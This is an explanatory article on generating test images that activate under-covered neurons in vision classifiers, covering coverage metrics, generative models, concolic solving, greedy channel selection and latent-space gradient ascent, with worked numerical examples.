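# Generating test images that activate under-covered neurons in a vision network

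## Neurons, coverage measures and image generators

An image-recognition network is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Developers usually judge one by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Accuracy measures only the network's outputs. The test images may never activate some units inside the network, or may activate them only within a narrow range. If one of those units contributes to wrong answers, the accuracy figure does not show this.

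*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed counting the neurons that a test set activates and then making new images to activate the rest. In much of the later work, the new images come from a generative model, a second neural network that turns random numbers into pictures. This second network is the *generator*, and the network whose behaviour the tester wants to examine is the *network under test*.

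### Neurons, activations and channels

A neuron is one small calculation inside the network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

```
activation = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)
```

The inputs a₁, a₂ and so on come from the neurons of the previous layer, or from the pixels if the neuron is in the first layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) that a common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.4 and the output is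 0. Once training has set the weights and biases, the output depends only on the image, and it is called the neuron's *activation* for that image.

Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers to larger things such as a wheel or a nose. Pei and colleagues caution, however, that one cannot always tie a neuron to a particular object.

Vision networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Each of these layers has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights (3 by 3, for example), and applies every filter at every position of its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel*, or feature map. The neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image they receive. If one neuron responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner, its neighbour responds to the same kind of edge one step further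 along.

A "neuron" in a published coverage table is often a whole channel, with some summary of the channel's grid, such as the average, used as its activation. For example, Pei and colleagues give VGG-16, a well-known classifier of photographs, 14,888 neurons. Counting each channel of the convolutional and pooling layers once (pooling layers shrink the grids) and adding the 9,192 units of the last three layers gives exactly that total. In the strict sense, with one neuron per position in each channel, the first layer alone has 64 channels of 224 by 224 positions, or more than three million neurons.

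### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Counting active neurons comes from ordinary software testing. A tester runs a program on a set of inputs and records which instructions ran (statement coverage) and which branches of each "if" were taken (branch coverage). An instruction that never ran may contain an error that those tests could not have exposed. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that malfunctions only when its input equals one particular hexadecimal number, which random testing will almost never hit. Some safety standards set a coverage target. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

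Statement coverage is nearly useless when applied directly to a neural network, because the code is a long series of multiplications and additions, and practically all of it runs on every image. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of fifteen networks and found that the ten inputs executed every line of the code in all cases. The sizes of the activations do differ between images, so they measured coverage of neurons instead of statements. They reasoned that a neuron with an output of 0 adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, much as a skipped instruction adds nothing to a program's result. The same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons, and they covered between 0.3% and 1.5% on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

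The analogy is imperfect, because an instruction either runs or does not, while an activation can take any value in a range. The tester has to choose a cut-off, the *activation threshold* t. *Neuron coverage* is then the share of neurons that at least one image in the test set pushes past the threshold. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test images and out(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on image x:

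```
NC(T, t) = |{ n in N : there exists x in T with out(n, x) > t }| / |N|
```

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where this one has "there exists x". That is a slip, because *DeepXplore* describes its experiments as counting a neuron as covered when its output passes the threshold for at least one input. A network with four neurons and a test set of three images shows the difference.

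| Neuron | Image A | Image B | Image C | Highest | Covered at t = 0.5 | Covered at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | yes |

At a threshold of 0.5 the coverage is 2/4, and at 0.3 it is 3/4. Only the highest activation in each row matters, so adding an image can raise coverage but never lower it. Under the "for all" reading, coverage would be 0/4 at both thresholds, because no neuron passes either threshold on every image, and adding images could not raise it. Neuron 3 never fires, so it is an *under-covered neuron*. Neuron 4 is also under-covered, though less so, because the test set activates it only in the lower part of its range. To improve this test set, a tester would look for an image that raises neuron 3 above the threshold.

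The choice of threshold can change neuron coverage so much that a coverage figure reported without its threshold is nearly meaningless. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage of LeNet-1, a small classifier of handwritten digits, on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a widely used set of such digits. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 30.95% at 0.5 and 23.81% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger network that classifies small colour photographs, coverage was 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

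The coverage figure depends on how activations are scaled as well as on the threshold. Layers differ in the typical size of their activations, so in their comparison with code coverage Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer to run from 0 to 1, subtracting the layer's smallest output and dividing by the difference between the largest and the smallest. A threshold of 0.75 then marks the point three-quarters of the way from the layer's smallest output to its largest, rather than a fixed output, and the strongest neuron in the layer always passes.

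*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces all such coverage measures back to *DeepXplore* but also reports growing doubts about their reliability. One later measure, filter coverage, uses the channel as its unit. A channel is active on an image when more than half of its neurons give a positive output, and covered when at least one image activates it.

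### Measures that use the training range

Neuron coverage counts an activation of 0.51 the same as one of 5.1. Ma and colleagues defined finer measures based on the training data. They run all the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). The interval between these two values is the neuron's major function region, and everything below or above it is a corner-case region.

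The measure for the inside of the interval is *k-multisection neuron coverage*. It cuts each neuron's interval into k equal sections and asks how many of them the test images reach:

```
KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections that some x in T reaches, summed over all n) / (k × |N|)
```

For the outside there are two measures. Let U be the set of neurons that some test image drives above high(n), and L the set of neurons that some test image drives below low(n). *Neuron boundary coverage* counts both kinds of excursion, and *strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper kind:

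```
NBC(T)  = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)
SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|
```

Suppose every neuron in the four-neuron network ranged from 0 to 0.85 on the training images, and k is 5, so each section is 0.17 wide. Neuron 1 reaches two sections (with 0.3 and 0.8), neuron 2 reaches three, neuron 3 reaches one and neuron 4 reaches three, for a total of 9 out of 20, or 45%. Neuron 3 counts here even though it never fires, because its training range includes 0. With k at 2, the same images would reach 6 of 8 sections, or 75%, so k needs to be stated, just as the threshold does. The choice of k also affects coverage in real networks. Ma and colleagues found that the MNIST test images reached 64.5% of the sections in LeNet-1 with k at 1,000 and 37.3% with k at 10,000.

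Only image A produces an activation outside the training range, raising neuron 1 to 0.9. Strong neuron activation coverage is therefore 1/4, and neuron boundary coverage is 1/8. If these are ReLU neurons, neuron boundary coverage cannot exceed 4/8, because their output cannot go below 0, which is already the bottom of the training range.

K-multisection coverage can grade a collection of images, but it hardly separates one image from another. An image gives each neuron one activation, which usually falls into one section. Images B and C, for example, each reach four of the 20 sections. *DeepGini* (2019), which presents a method for deciding which tests to look at first, makes the general point that almost all single tests get the same score.

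Ordinary test images seldom push neuron activations outside the range seen in training, because they come from the same source as the training images. Across five networks and their standard test sets, Usman and colleagues found neuron boundary coverage between 0.58% and 5.55%, and strong neuron activation coverage between 0.87% and 6.46%. Ma and colleagues report much larger values for networks of the same design on the same digits. On LeNet-1, for instance, they report neuron boundary coverage of 43.3%, compared with 0.87% from Usman's team. The two teams used different software and probably different trained weights. Coverage percentages are hardly comparable unless they come from the same network and the same tool.

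Artificial images can raise these numbers. When Ma and colleagues supplemented 5,000 ImageNet test images with copies containing small, deliberately misleading pixel changes, neuron boundary coverage of the classifier ResNet-50 rose from 4.1% to as much as 11.5%. Such copies stay very close to the originals, while a generative model can produce images that differ much more from any existing one.

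### Generators and latent vectors

A generator is a function that turns a list of numbers, called the *latent vector*, into an image. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. The tester draws a latent vector at random, typically taking each entry from the standard normal distribution. A small change to the vector may alter the slant of a digit or the colour of a car.

The latent space is useful to testers mainly because it leaves out most meaningless images. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, and almost all of them look like static. A generator trained on handwritten digits confines the search to a region where most images look more or less like digits. Three families of generator are in common use.

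A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a training image and returns a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent vector. The training program draws a vector from that distribution, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Training reduces the sum of two quantities. The first is the difference between the original image and the reconstruction, which forces the vector to carry enough information to rebuild the image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal distribution. Keeping it small packs the vectors of all the training images into one region without large gaps. After training, the tester can therefore draw a new vector from the standard normal distribution and expect the decoder to produce a plausible image. To start from a particular photograph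 instead, the tester can use the encoder to get its latent vector.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also consists of two networks, but they train against each other. The discriminator receives real and generated images and scores how real each one looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart while adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. The generator never receives a real image and improves only through these scores. GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable. A known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image found in the data. This is a problem for testers because the missing kinds may be the ones that would activate an inactive neuron. Many GANs are conditional, meaning they take a class label along with the latent vector, so a tester can request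 an image of a 7.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a picture emerges. The starting noise serves as the latent vector. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt that guides each step, and they work on a compressed form of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

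Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran a GAN, a VAE and Stable Diffusion on the same tasks. For MNIST digits, the GAN used latent vectors of 100 numbers, the VAE 400 and Stable Diffusion 16,384. Stable Diffusion's vector is longer than the digit's own 784 pixels because the model works at the scale of much larger images. It also took about 961 milliseconds per image, against 0.27 for the VAE and 0.7 for the GAN, which matters a great deal when a search has to try thousands of images. The VAE did poorly on photographs. The network under test recognised 14 of its 100 teddy bears, compared with 85 of the GAN's and 87 of the diffusion model's.

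### Valid images and correct labels

None of the coverage formulas uses a label. A picture of static that sends neuron 3 to 0.6 covers that neuron as well as a photograph would. To find a fault, testers also need a way to tell whether the network's answer is wrong, and a newly generated image has no correct label to check against. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Pei and colleagues sidestepped it by running several networks on each image and treating disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was wrong. This method requires more than one network and misses errors they all share.

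Some images have no correct label for a classifier to return. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a well-made square-root function rejects a negative number, whereas an animal classifier given a picture of a car will return the name of an animal. They define a *valid image* as one that a human can confidently label within the classifier's domain. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism. A heavily altered photograph of a dog may look unrealistic, but it is a fair test if it is still plainly a dog.

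To label a valid test image, testers usually start from a *seed image* that has a known label and that the network under test classifies correctly, change it slightly, and assume that the label still holds. With a GAN or a diffusion model, the seed may itself be a generated image, whose label comes from the class or prompt that the tester requested. Both approaches rely on *label preservation*, which means that the new image still shows the class it is supposed to show. If the changes turn a 5 into what any reader would call a 3, and the network classifies it as a 3, the testing tool records an error even though the classification is correct.

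Such cases are common enough to change a result. In one of their MNIST runs with the diffusion model, Maryam and colleagues obtained 44 images that the network under test apparently misclassified. Two human judges agreed that 20 of them showed a digit, and only 6 still showed the same digit as the seed. Riccio and Tonella found a similar problem with photographs of house numbers, where an average of 38% of the valid images across five testing tools had kept their label.

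Both teams were searching for misclassifications, which probably made the drift worse, because turning a 5 into a 3 is an easy way to stop a classifier from outputting "5". A search for images that activate a neuron doesn't specifically favor changing the label, but it can still do so unless the tester builds in a way to prevent it.

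## Finding the gaps and choosing which neurons to target

Before generating images, a tester needs a list of the under-covered neurons. The tester only needs to run the test set through the network once, using a script to record each neuron's highest activation and the image that produced it. Running the training images through the network as well gives the range of each neuron's activations on those images, which later helps explain the gaps.

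With ReLU neurons, the script should also record each neuron's sum before the ReLU turns negative values into 0. Neuron 3 in the four-neuron table outputs 0.0 on all three images, but its sum could be −0.1 on image A and −4 on image B. Image A would then be a much better seed image for activating neuron 3.

### Settings that change the list

There is no standard activation threshold. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as a parameter the developer defines, and Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. A higher threshold leaves more neurons uncovered and makes each one harder to activate.

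The same threshold can be lenient for one network and strict for another. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) measured coverage at a range of thresholds on small LeNet digit classifiers and on VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers. As the threshold rose, coverage on LeNet fell quickly and then levelled off, while on VGG it fell increasingly steeply. Above a threshold of 0.6, coverage rose with network depth. It therefore makes sense to compute the list at several thresholds and start with the neurons that appear on it every time, such as neuron 3 in the four-neuron table.

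Rescaling the activations can remove a neuron from the list without any new image. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 make up one layer and neurons 3 and 4 make up the next. Pei and colleagues rescale each layer separately for each image. On image B, neuron 3 outputs 0.0 and neuron 4 outputs 0.1, so rescaling turns these values into 0 and 1. Neuron 4 now counts as covered at any threshold below 1, even though image B hardly activates it. The effect is usually milder in real layers because they have many more neurons, but rescaling still stretches the values in a layer where every activation is weak.

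An alternative is to divide each neuron's activation by its highest value in training. If neuron 4's highest training value was 0.42, its 0.4 on image C becomes 0.95, so it is not under-covered. Ma and colleagues also define *top-k neuron coverage*, which needs no threshold. Under this measure, a neuron is covered if it is among the k most active in its layer on at least one image. With k at 1, only neuron 3 remains under-covered.

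The tester also has to decide whether to count single neurons or whole channels. Suppose each of the two layers is a single channel with two positions, so that channel X consists of neurons 1 and 2, and channel Y of neurons 3 and 4. If a channel's score is the average of its neurons, X scores 0.5 on all three images and never exceeds a threshold of 0.5, even though neuron 1 reached 0.9. If the score is the maximum instead, X reaches 0.9 and Y reaches 0.4.

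| Unit | Scaling | Gaps at t = 0.5 | Gaps at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | none | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Single neuron | by layer | 3 | 3 |
| Channel, by its average | none | X and Y | Y |
| Channel, by its highest neuron | none | Y | none |

Neuron 3 disappears from the last row at t = 0.3 because it shares a filter with neuron 4. If neuron 4 fires, the filter works, and neuron 3 is inactive only because the filter's pattern has not yet appeared at its position. Making an image just to activate such a neuron is often not worthwhile. For example, MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so a first-layer neuron at the edge receives the same black patch from nearly every digit.

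Channels are usually the more sensible unit in convolutional layers, while single neurons remain the natural unit in fully connected layers, where each neuron has its own weights. In both cases, a threshold set as a fraction of the unit's own activation range on the training data is easier to justify than a single threshold for the whole network.

### Why a neuron stays uncovered

A neuron may be listed as under-covered because the threshold is too high, it responds to something rare, no input can activate it, or it responds only to images outside the intended domain. Only some of these neurons are worth generating images for, and the checks that take the least effort come first.

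To check the threshold, the tester compares it with the neuron's highest activation in training. If no training image passes the threshold, covering the neuron requires an activation above its training range. This can be a legitimate aim for boundary coverage, but a tester who only wants ordinary activity should lower the threshold.

If some training images pass the threshold and no test image does, the neuron probably responds to something the test set lacks. Looking at the twenty or so training images that activate it most will often show what that is. It may be a missing class. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, ran 100 images of each digit through three LeNet networks and found that images of the same digit produced very similar activations. Pei and colleagues had measured the same tendency on LeNet-5, where each image activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons (by their count).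 Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9.

Pei and colleagues took the result as evidence that neuron coverage reflects how many of the network's learned rules a test set exercises. Pu and colleagues instead argued that an image's class largely determines which neurons it activates, so raising coverage blindly is unreasonable. Both findings suggest that a tester with a list of gaps should first check which classes and conditions the test set contains. If snow scenes are missing and real photographs of snow are easy to get, the tester doesn't need a generator.

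A neuron that no input can activate is dead, and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls it *stably inactive*. If the largest sum a neuron can reach over all valid inputs is 0 or less, it always outputs 0. This maximum is easy to compute in the first layer. With pixels between 0 and 1, it is the bias plus all the positive weights. A neuron with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1 can reach 2.1, so it is alive. One with weights −2 and −3 and a bias of −0.1 can reach at most −0.1, so it is dead.

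In later layers the inputs depend on one another, so the exact answer requires a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each earlier ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and the solver searches over all the combinations. The same calculation can show that a threshold is out of reach. For example, if the largest possible activation is 0.3, no image will pass 0.5. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) put the limit for verification methods based on constraint solvers at hundreds of neurons.

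Dead neurons should be excluded from both the target list and the coverage total, since they never affect the network's output. Some training methods produce more of them. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions earlier work that induced stable neurons with ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights.

The remaining explanation, that the neuron responds only to images outside the intended domain, is the hardest to confirm. For MNIST, *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* treats every setting of 784 pixels between 0 and 1 as a valid input, and nearly all of these look like static. A proof that a neuron is dead over this whole set also covers the digits. But if the solver finds an input that activates the neuron, that input may be static, so it doesn't show that a digit would activate the neuron too. The solver can't exclude the static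 because nobody has a formula for "looks like a digit".

The tester can judge only indirectly whether a neuron has a valid trigger. If a search over raw pixels activates the neuron easily but only with noise, and no training or generated image comes close, the neuron probably has no valid trigger. But the generator may also be unable to make the right kind of image, so the neuron should stay on record as unexplained. Pei and colleagues found such neurons, which were very hard to activate, in the fully connected layers of their vision networks. They excluded those layers when they timed how long *DeepXplore* took to reach 100% coverage, so that figure leaves out the hardest cases.

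### Concolic testing and reachability

A solver can also directly produce an image that activates the target neuron. Concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing, alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations for a new input. Sun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in their tool DeepConcolic.

In its concrete step, DeepConcolic runs the current test images and selects the inactive neuron closest to activating, with the image that brought it there as the seed. Because the sums differ in scale between layers, the tool multiplies each one by a factor for its layer, which Sun and colleagues estimate from a large sample of inputs. For example, if the lowest sums are about −10 in one layer and −100 in the next, a sum of −2 in the later layer is nearer to activation than a sum of −1 in the earlier one. Choosing the closest neuron saves effort but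 leaves those that are harder to activate until last. *DeepXplore* instead picks an inactive neuron at random.

The symbolic step turns "activate this neuron" into a linear programme, which is an optimisation problem with only linear constraints and no whole-number variables. A ReLU network is not linear, because each neuron is either on (output equal to its sum) or off (output 0). Once the on-or-off state of every earlier neuron is fixed, however, everything up to the target is plain multiplication and addition. Sun and colleagues fix these states to what they are for the seed image and reverse only the target's state. With u for a neuron's sum, v for its output, s for the seed image and x for the new image, the programme is:

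```
minimise    d
subject to  |x_i − s_i| ≤ d      for every pixel i
            u = Σ w·v + b        for every neuron up to the target
            u ≥ 0 and v = u      for each earlier neuron that the seed turns on
            u < 0 and v = 0      for each earlier neuron that the seed turns off
            u_target ≥ 0
```

"Earlier" means in a layer before the target's. Neurons in the same layer or later are unconstrained because they do not affect the target. Minimising d, the largest change to any pixel, keeps the new image close to the seed. To use a threshold t other than 0, the tester replaces the last line with u_target > t.

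If the solver finds a solution, the pixels of x form an image that activates the neuron. If it finds none, the programme is infeasible, which means only that no image activates the target *while every earlier neuron keeps the state it had for the seed*. A small network shows the difference. It has two pixels x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two first-layer neurons:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
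target sum = 0.5·h₁ + h₂ − 0.6
```

For the seed (0.8, 0.2), h₁ is on and h₂ is off. With those states fixed, the target sum is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6, which is at most −0.1, so the programme is infeasible. But the image (0.1, 0.9) turns h₁ off and h₂ on, which gives a target sum of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the neuron is reachable from a different seed.

To prove a neuron unreachable this way, the tester would have to show that the programme is infeasible for every combination of states. Twenty earlier neurons already allow up to 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. The mixed-integer programme can determine whether the neuron is reachable because it does not fix the states in advance, which is also why it takes much more computation. DeepConcolic lists a target as a failure when it reaches its computing limit, so a neuron on that list is not necessarily dead.

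In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the linear programme started from a single image and reached an average neuron coverage of 97.60% on an MNIST network and 84.98% on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A different search, which limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes, reached 95.91% on MNIST and 98.63% on CIFAR-10. So roughly one neuron in seven on CIFAR-10 stayed inactive in the linear-programme runs even though some image could activate it. *DeepXplore* reached 77.56% to 83.25% on the same two datasets but finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic was allowed up to 12 hours.

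### Greedy channel selection

Even without dead neurons, the list of targets can be far too long. Choi, Son and colleagues faced this problem in *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) because their generator, FtGAN, needs separate training for each channel it controls. Training took ten minutes per channel for a network that reads house numbers and an hour per channel for one that analyses faces. At an hour each, training for the 4,224 convolutional channels of VGG-16 would take 176 days.

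They test a few channels that stand in for the rest. They define a channel's *intensity* as the sum of its neurons' activations, run a set of images through the network, and compute the Pearson correlation between the intensities of every pair of channels. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. A channel counts as indirectly tested if its correlation with some chosen channel is at least a threshold θ. They then look for the smallest set of chosen channels that leaves no channel untested.

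Take five channels with these correlations and set θ to 0.5:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| **Q** | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **R** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| **S** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **T** | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each channel has a set of possible stand-ins, which includes the channel itself:

```
P: {P, Q, R}    Q: {P, Q}    R: {P, R, S}    S: {R, S}    T: {T}
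```

The tester needs the smallest selection that contains at least one member of each set. This is the *minimal hitting set* problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Choi and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the channel that accounts for the most channels still untested. P and R both account for three, so suppose it picks P, which accounts for P, Q and R. That leaves S and T. Neither accounts for the other, so the algorithm adds both, and the selection is P, S and T. No smaller selection exists, because {P, Q}, {R, S} and {T} share no members, so each needs its own pick. With θ at 0.3, R would account for P, Q and S as well as itself, and the selection would shrink to R and T.

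The printed algorithm selects the channel that accounts for the *fewest* untested channels, which must be a mistake for "most". It also considers only untested channels, but the guarantee that Choi and colleagues cite applies to the greedy algorithm that can pick any channel. That guarantee limits the selection to at most ln(n) + 1 times the smallest possible size for n channels.

We also need to decide in advance whether negative correlations count, because the paper's text includes them but its formula excludes them. If they count, P can also substitute for T, since lowering P tends to raise T, so two channels (P and S) are enough.

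Choi and colleagues choose stand-ins for all channels, including those that the test set already covers well. A tester can save work by keeping only the sets for the under-covered channels. If only Q and R are under-covered, one round of training is enough for both, because P is in both sets. However, correlations are least certain for under-covered channels. A dead channel has a constant intensity, so its correlation is undefined, and the correlation of a channel that rarely fires is based on only a handful of images. Computing the correlations on the much larger training set helps with the second problem.

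To measure the benefit, Choi and colleagues generated images for two networks, a LeNet trained on house numbers and an AlexNet trained on celebrity faces. They varied θ from 0.2 to 0.5, which gave selections of between 2 and 22 channels, and made 2,000 images for each selected channel. The measure was channel boundary coverage, the share of all channels that at least one generated image drives above their highest intensity in training. They compared the greedy selection with three alternatives:

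- the same number of channels picked at random, with the same generator
- an iterative gradient attack, which changes the pixels in small steps to make the network err
- TensorFuzz, a tool that alters images at random and keeps those whose activations differ from earlier ones

All four methods produced the same number of images. The greedy selection reached the highest coverage on both networks, and TensorFuzz covered less than 35% of the channels.

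Only the comparison with random selection isolates the effect of choosing channels well. The gradient attack and TensorFuzz do not target particular channels, so their lower coverage may be due more to the generator than to the selection. A θ between 0.2 and 0.5 is also a low threshold for counting a channel as indirectly tested. At a correlation of 0.5, one channel accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other, and at 0.2 for only 4%. In the extended version of *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a plot for one seed image shows the chosen channel and its closest correlates changing as intended, while the other channels hardly change. A tester who relies on correlated channels should therefore run the generated images through the network and record which under-covered channels they activate.

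## Steering an existing generator towards a chosen neuron

After picking a target neuron, the tester can use gradient ascent to search for an image that activates it, which is usually much faster than using a solver. The gradient of the neuron's activation has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the activation, and repeating the step raises it further.

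The first coverage tools changed the pixels directly. If a trained generator feeds images to the network under test, the same method can change the generator's latent vector instead, so the generator produces every image along the way. The tester doesn't have to train anything new.

### Changing the pixels directly

*DeepXplore* combines the search for inactive neurons with a search for errors. Pei and colleagues start from a seed image x that several networks all assign to class c. They pick one of the networks, j, and a still inactive neuron n, both at random, and change the pixels to maximise:

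```
(sum of F_i(x)[c] over all i ≠ j)  −  λ₁ · F_j(x)[c]  +  λ₂ · f_n(x)
```

Here F_i(x)[c] is the probability that network i gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms make network j disagree with the others, and the third raises the neuron's output. To keep the images realistic, the tool can only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, alter a single rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens.

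The third term adds little coverage. In three runs with 2,000 MNIST seeds each, switching it on (λ₂ = 1 instead of 0) raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, for example from 69.4% to 70.6%. It also reduced the number of images on which the networks disagreed by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because the images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between a seed and its new images. These runs allowed only changes in brightness, so a larger distance mostly means a brighter or darker picture.

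The brightness restriction may also explain the small gain. The search could only make each seed darker or brighter, which is unlikely to activate an inactive neuron that responds to a particular shape.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks. Their tool lowers the probability of the original class, raises those of the next k classes, and adds the outputs of m target neurons:

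```
(c₁ + … + c_k)  −  c  +  λ · (n₁ + … + n_m)
```

By default, k is 4 and m is 10. DLFuzz records an error when the network's prediction for the changed image differs from its prediction for the seed. This assumes that the image still shows the same thing, so the tool keeps the changes too small to see. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 error-causing images and found that each still showed the same class as its seed.

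DLFuzz achieved between 1.10% and 5.59% higher neuron coverage than *DeepXplore* on six networks, with 20 seed images for each. Guo and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the target neurons: those activated often, those activated rarely, those with large weights, and those close to the threshold. All four gave similar coverage. The first did slightly better than the rest, which is odd because it targets neurons that have already been covered many times. Most of the gain probably came from other neurons that happened to activate along the way. An invisible change to a photograph of a dog can push a neuron over its threshold if it is already close, but it can't add the wheel needed to activate a neuron that responds to wheels.

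### Changing the latent vector

To make larger changes that still give a plausible picture, the tester freezes the weights of both the generator G and the network under test. The search starts from a latent vector z and changes only z, to maximise:

```
J(z) = h(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²
```

The first term, h, is the target neuron's *pre-activation*, its value before the ReLU. The second term penalizes unlikely latent vectors. If the generator's latent vectors come from the standard normal distribution, the log of a vector's probability density is a constant minus ‖z‖²/2, so the penalty grows as z becomes less likely. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the pre-activation.

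Each step needs the gradient of J with respect to z. The neuron depends on z only through the image x = G(z), so the chain rule gives:

```
∂J/∂z = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ · ∂h/∂x  −  2λz
z     ← z + η · ∂J/∂z
```

The program runs z forward through the generator and the network to get h. It then works backwards from the target neuron to the pixels, which gives ∂h/∂x, and from the pixels through the generator to z. Standard deep-learning software does this automatically if the two networks run as one. Any resizing or rescaling of pixels between them must be part of the same calculation, or the gradient will be wrong. The tester chooses a small step size η.

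A generator with a single latent number shows how this works. Let G(z) = (z, 1 − z), so that each image has two pixels whose values always add up to 1. Let the target's pre-activation be 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and the activation threshold 0.5. Substituting the generator's output gives:

```
h = 2z − (1 − z) − 0.5 = 3z − 1.5
```

The chain rule gives the same slope. The gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, −1) and the pixels change with z at the rates (1, −1), so the slope is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3.

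With a penalty of 1.5z², the gradient of J is 3 − 3z. Starting from z = 0.4 with a step size of 0.1, the search covers the neuron in two steps:

| Step | z | Image | h | ReLU output | Gradient of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.58 | (0.58, 0.42) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.706 | (0.706, 0.294) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.882 |

Two steps of the same size taken directly on the pixels, without a penalty, would lead from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.4). There h is 0.7, so the neuron is also covered, but the pixels add up to 1.2, and this generator can't make such an image. If the generator's images represent all plausible ones, the pixel search has produced an implausible image.

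The search has to use h rather than the neuron's output. At z = 0.4 the ReLU output is 0 and stays 0 for small changes in z, so its gradient is 0. Only the penalty's gradient of −1.2 would remain, and the first step would move z to 0.28, further from activating the neuron. *DeepXplore*'s third term also uses the output, so it has no effect on a ReLU neuron that is fully off until the other two terms happen to switch the neuron on.

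Too large a penalty can stop the search from covering a neuron even when the generator can easily make an image that covers it. If the penalty is 3z² instead of 1.5z², the gradient is 3 − 6z, and the search moves from 0.4 to 0.46, then to 0.484, and settles at 0.5, where h is 0 and the neuron stays uncovered. In general, a penalty of λz² puts the best z at 3/(2λ), and covering the neuron takes a z above 2/3, so λ must be below 2.25. In a real network we can't work out this limit in advance, so a tester should repeat a failed search with a smaller λ before recording the neuron as out of reach.

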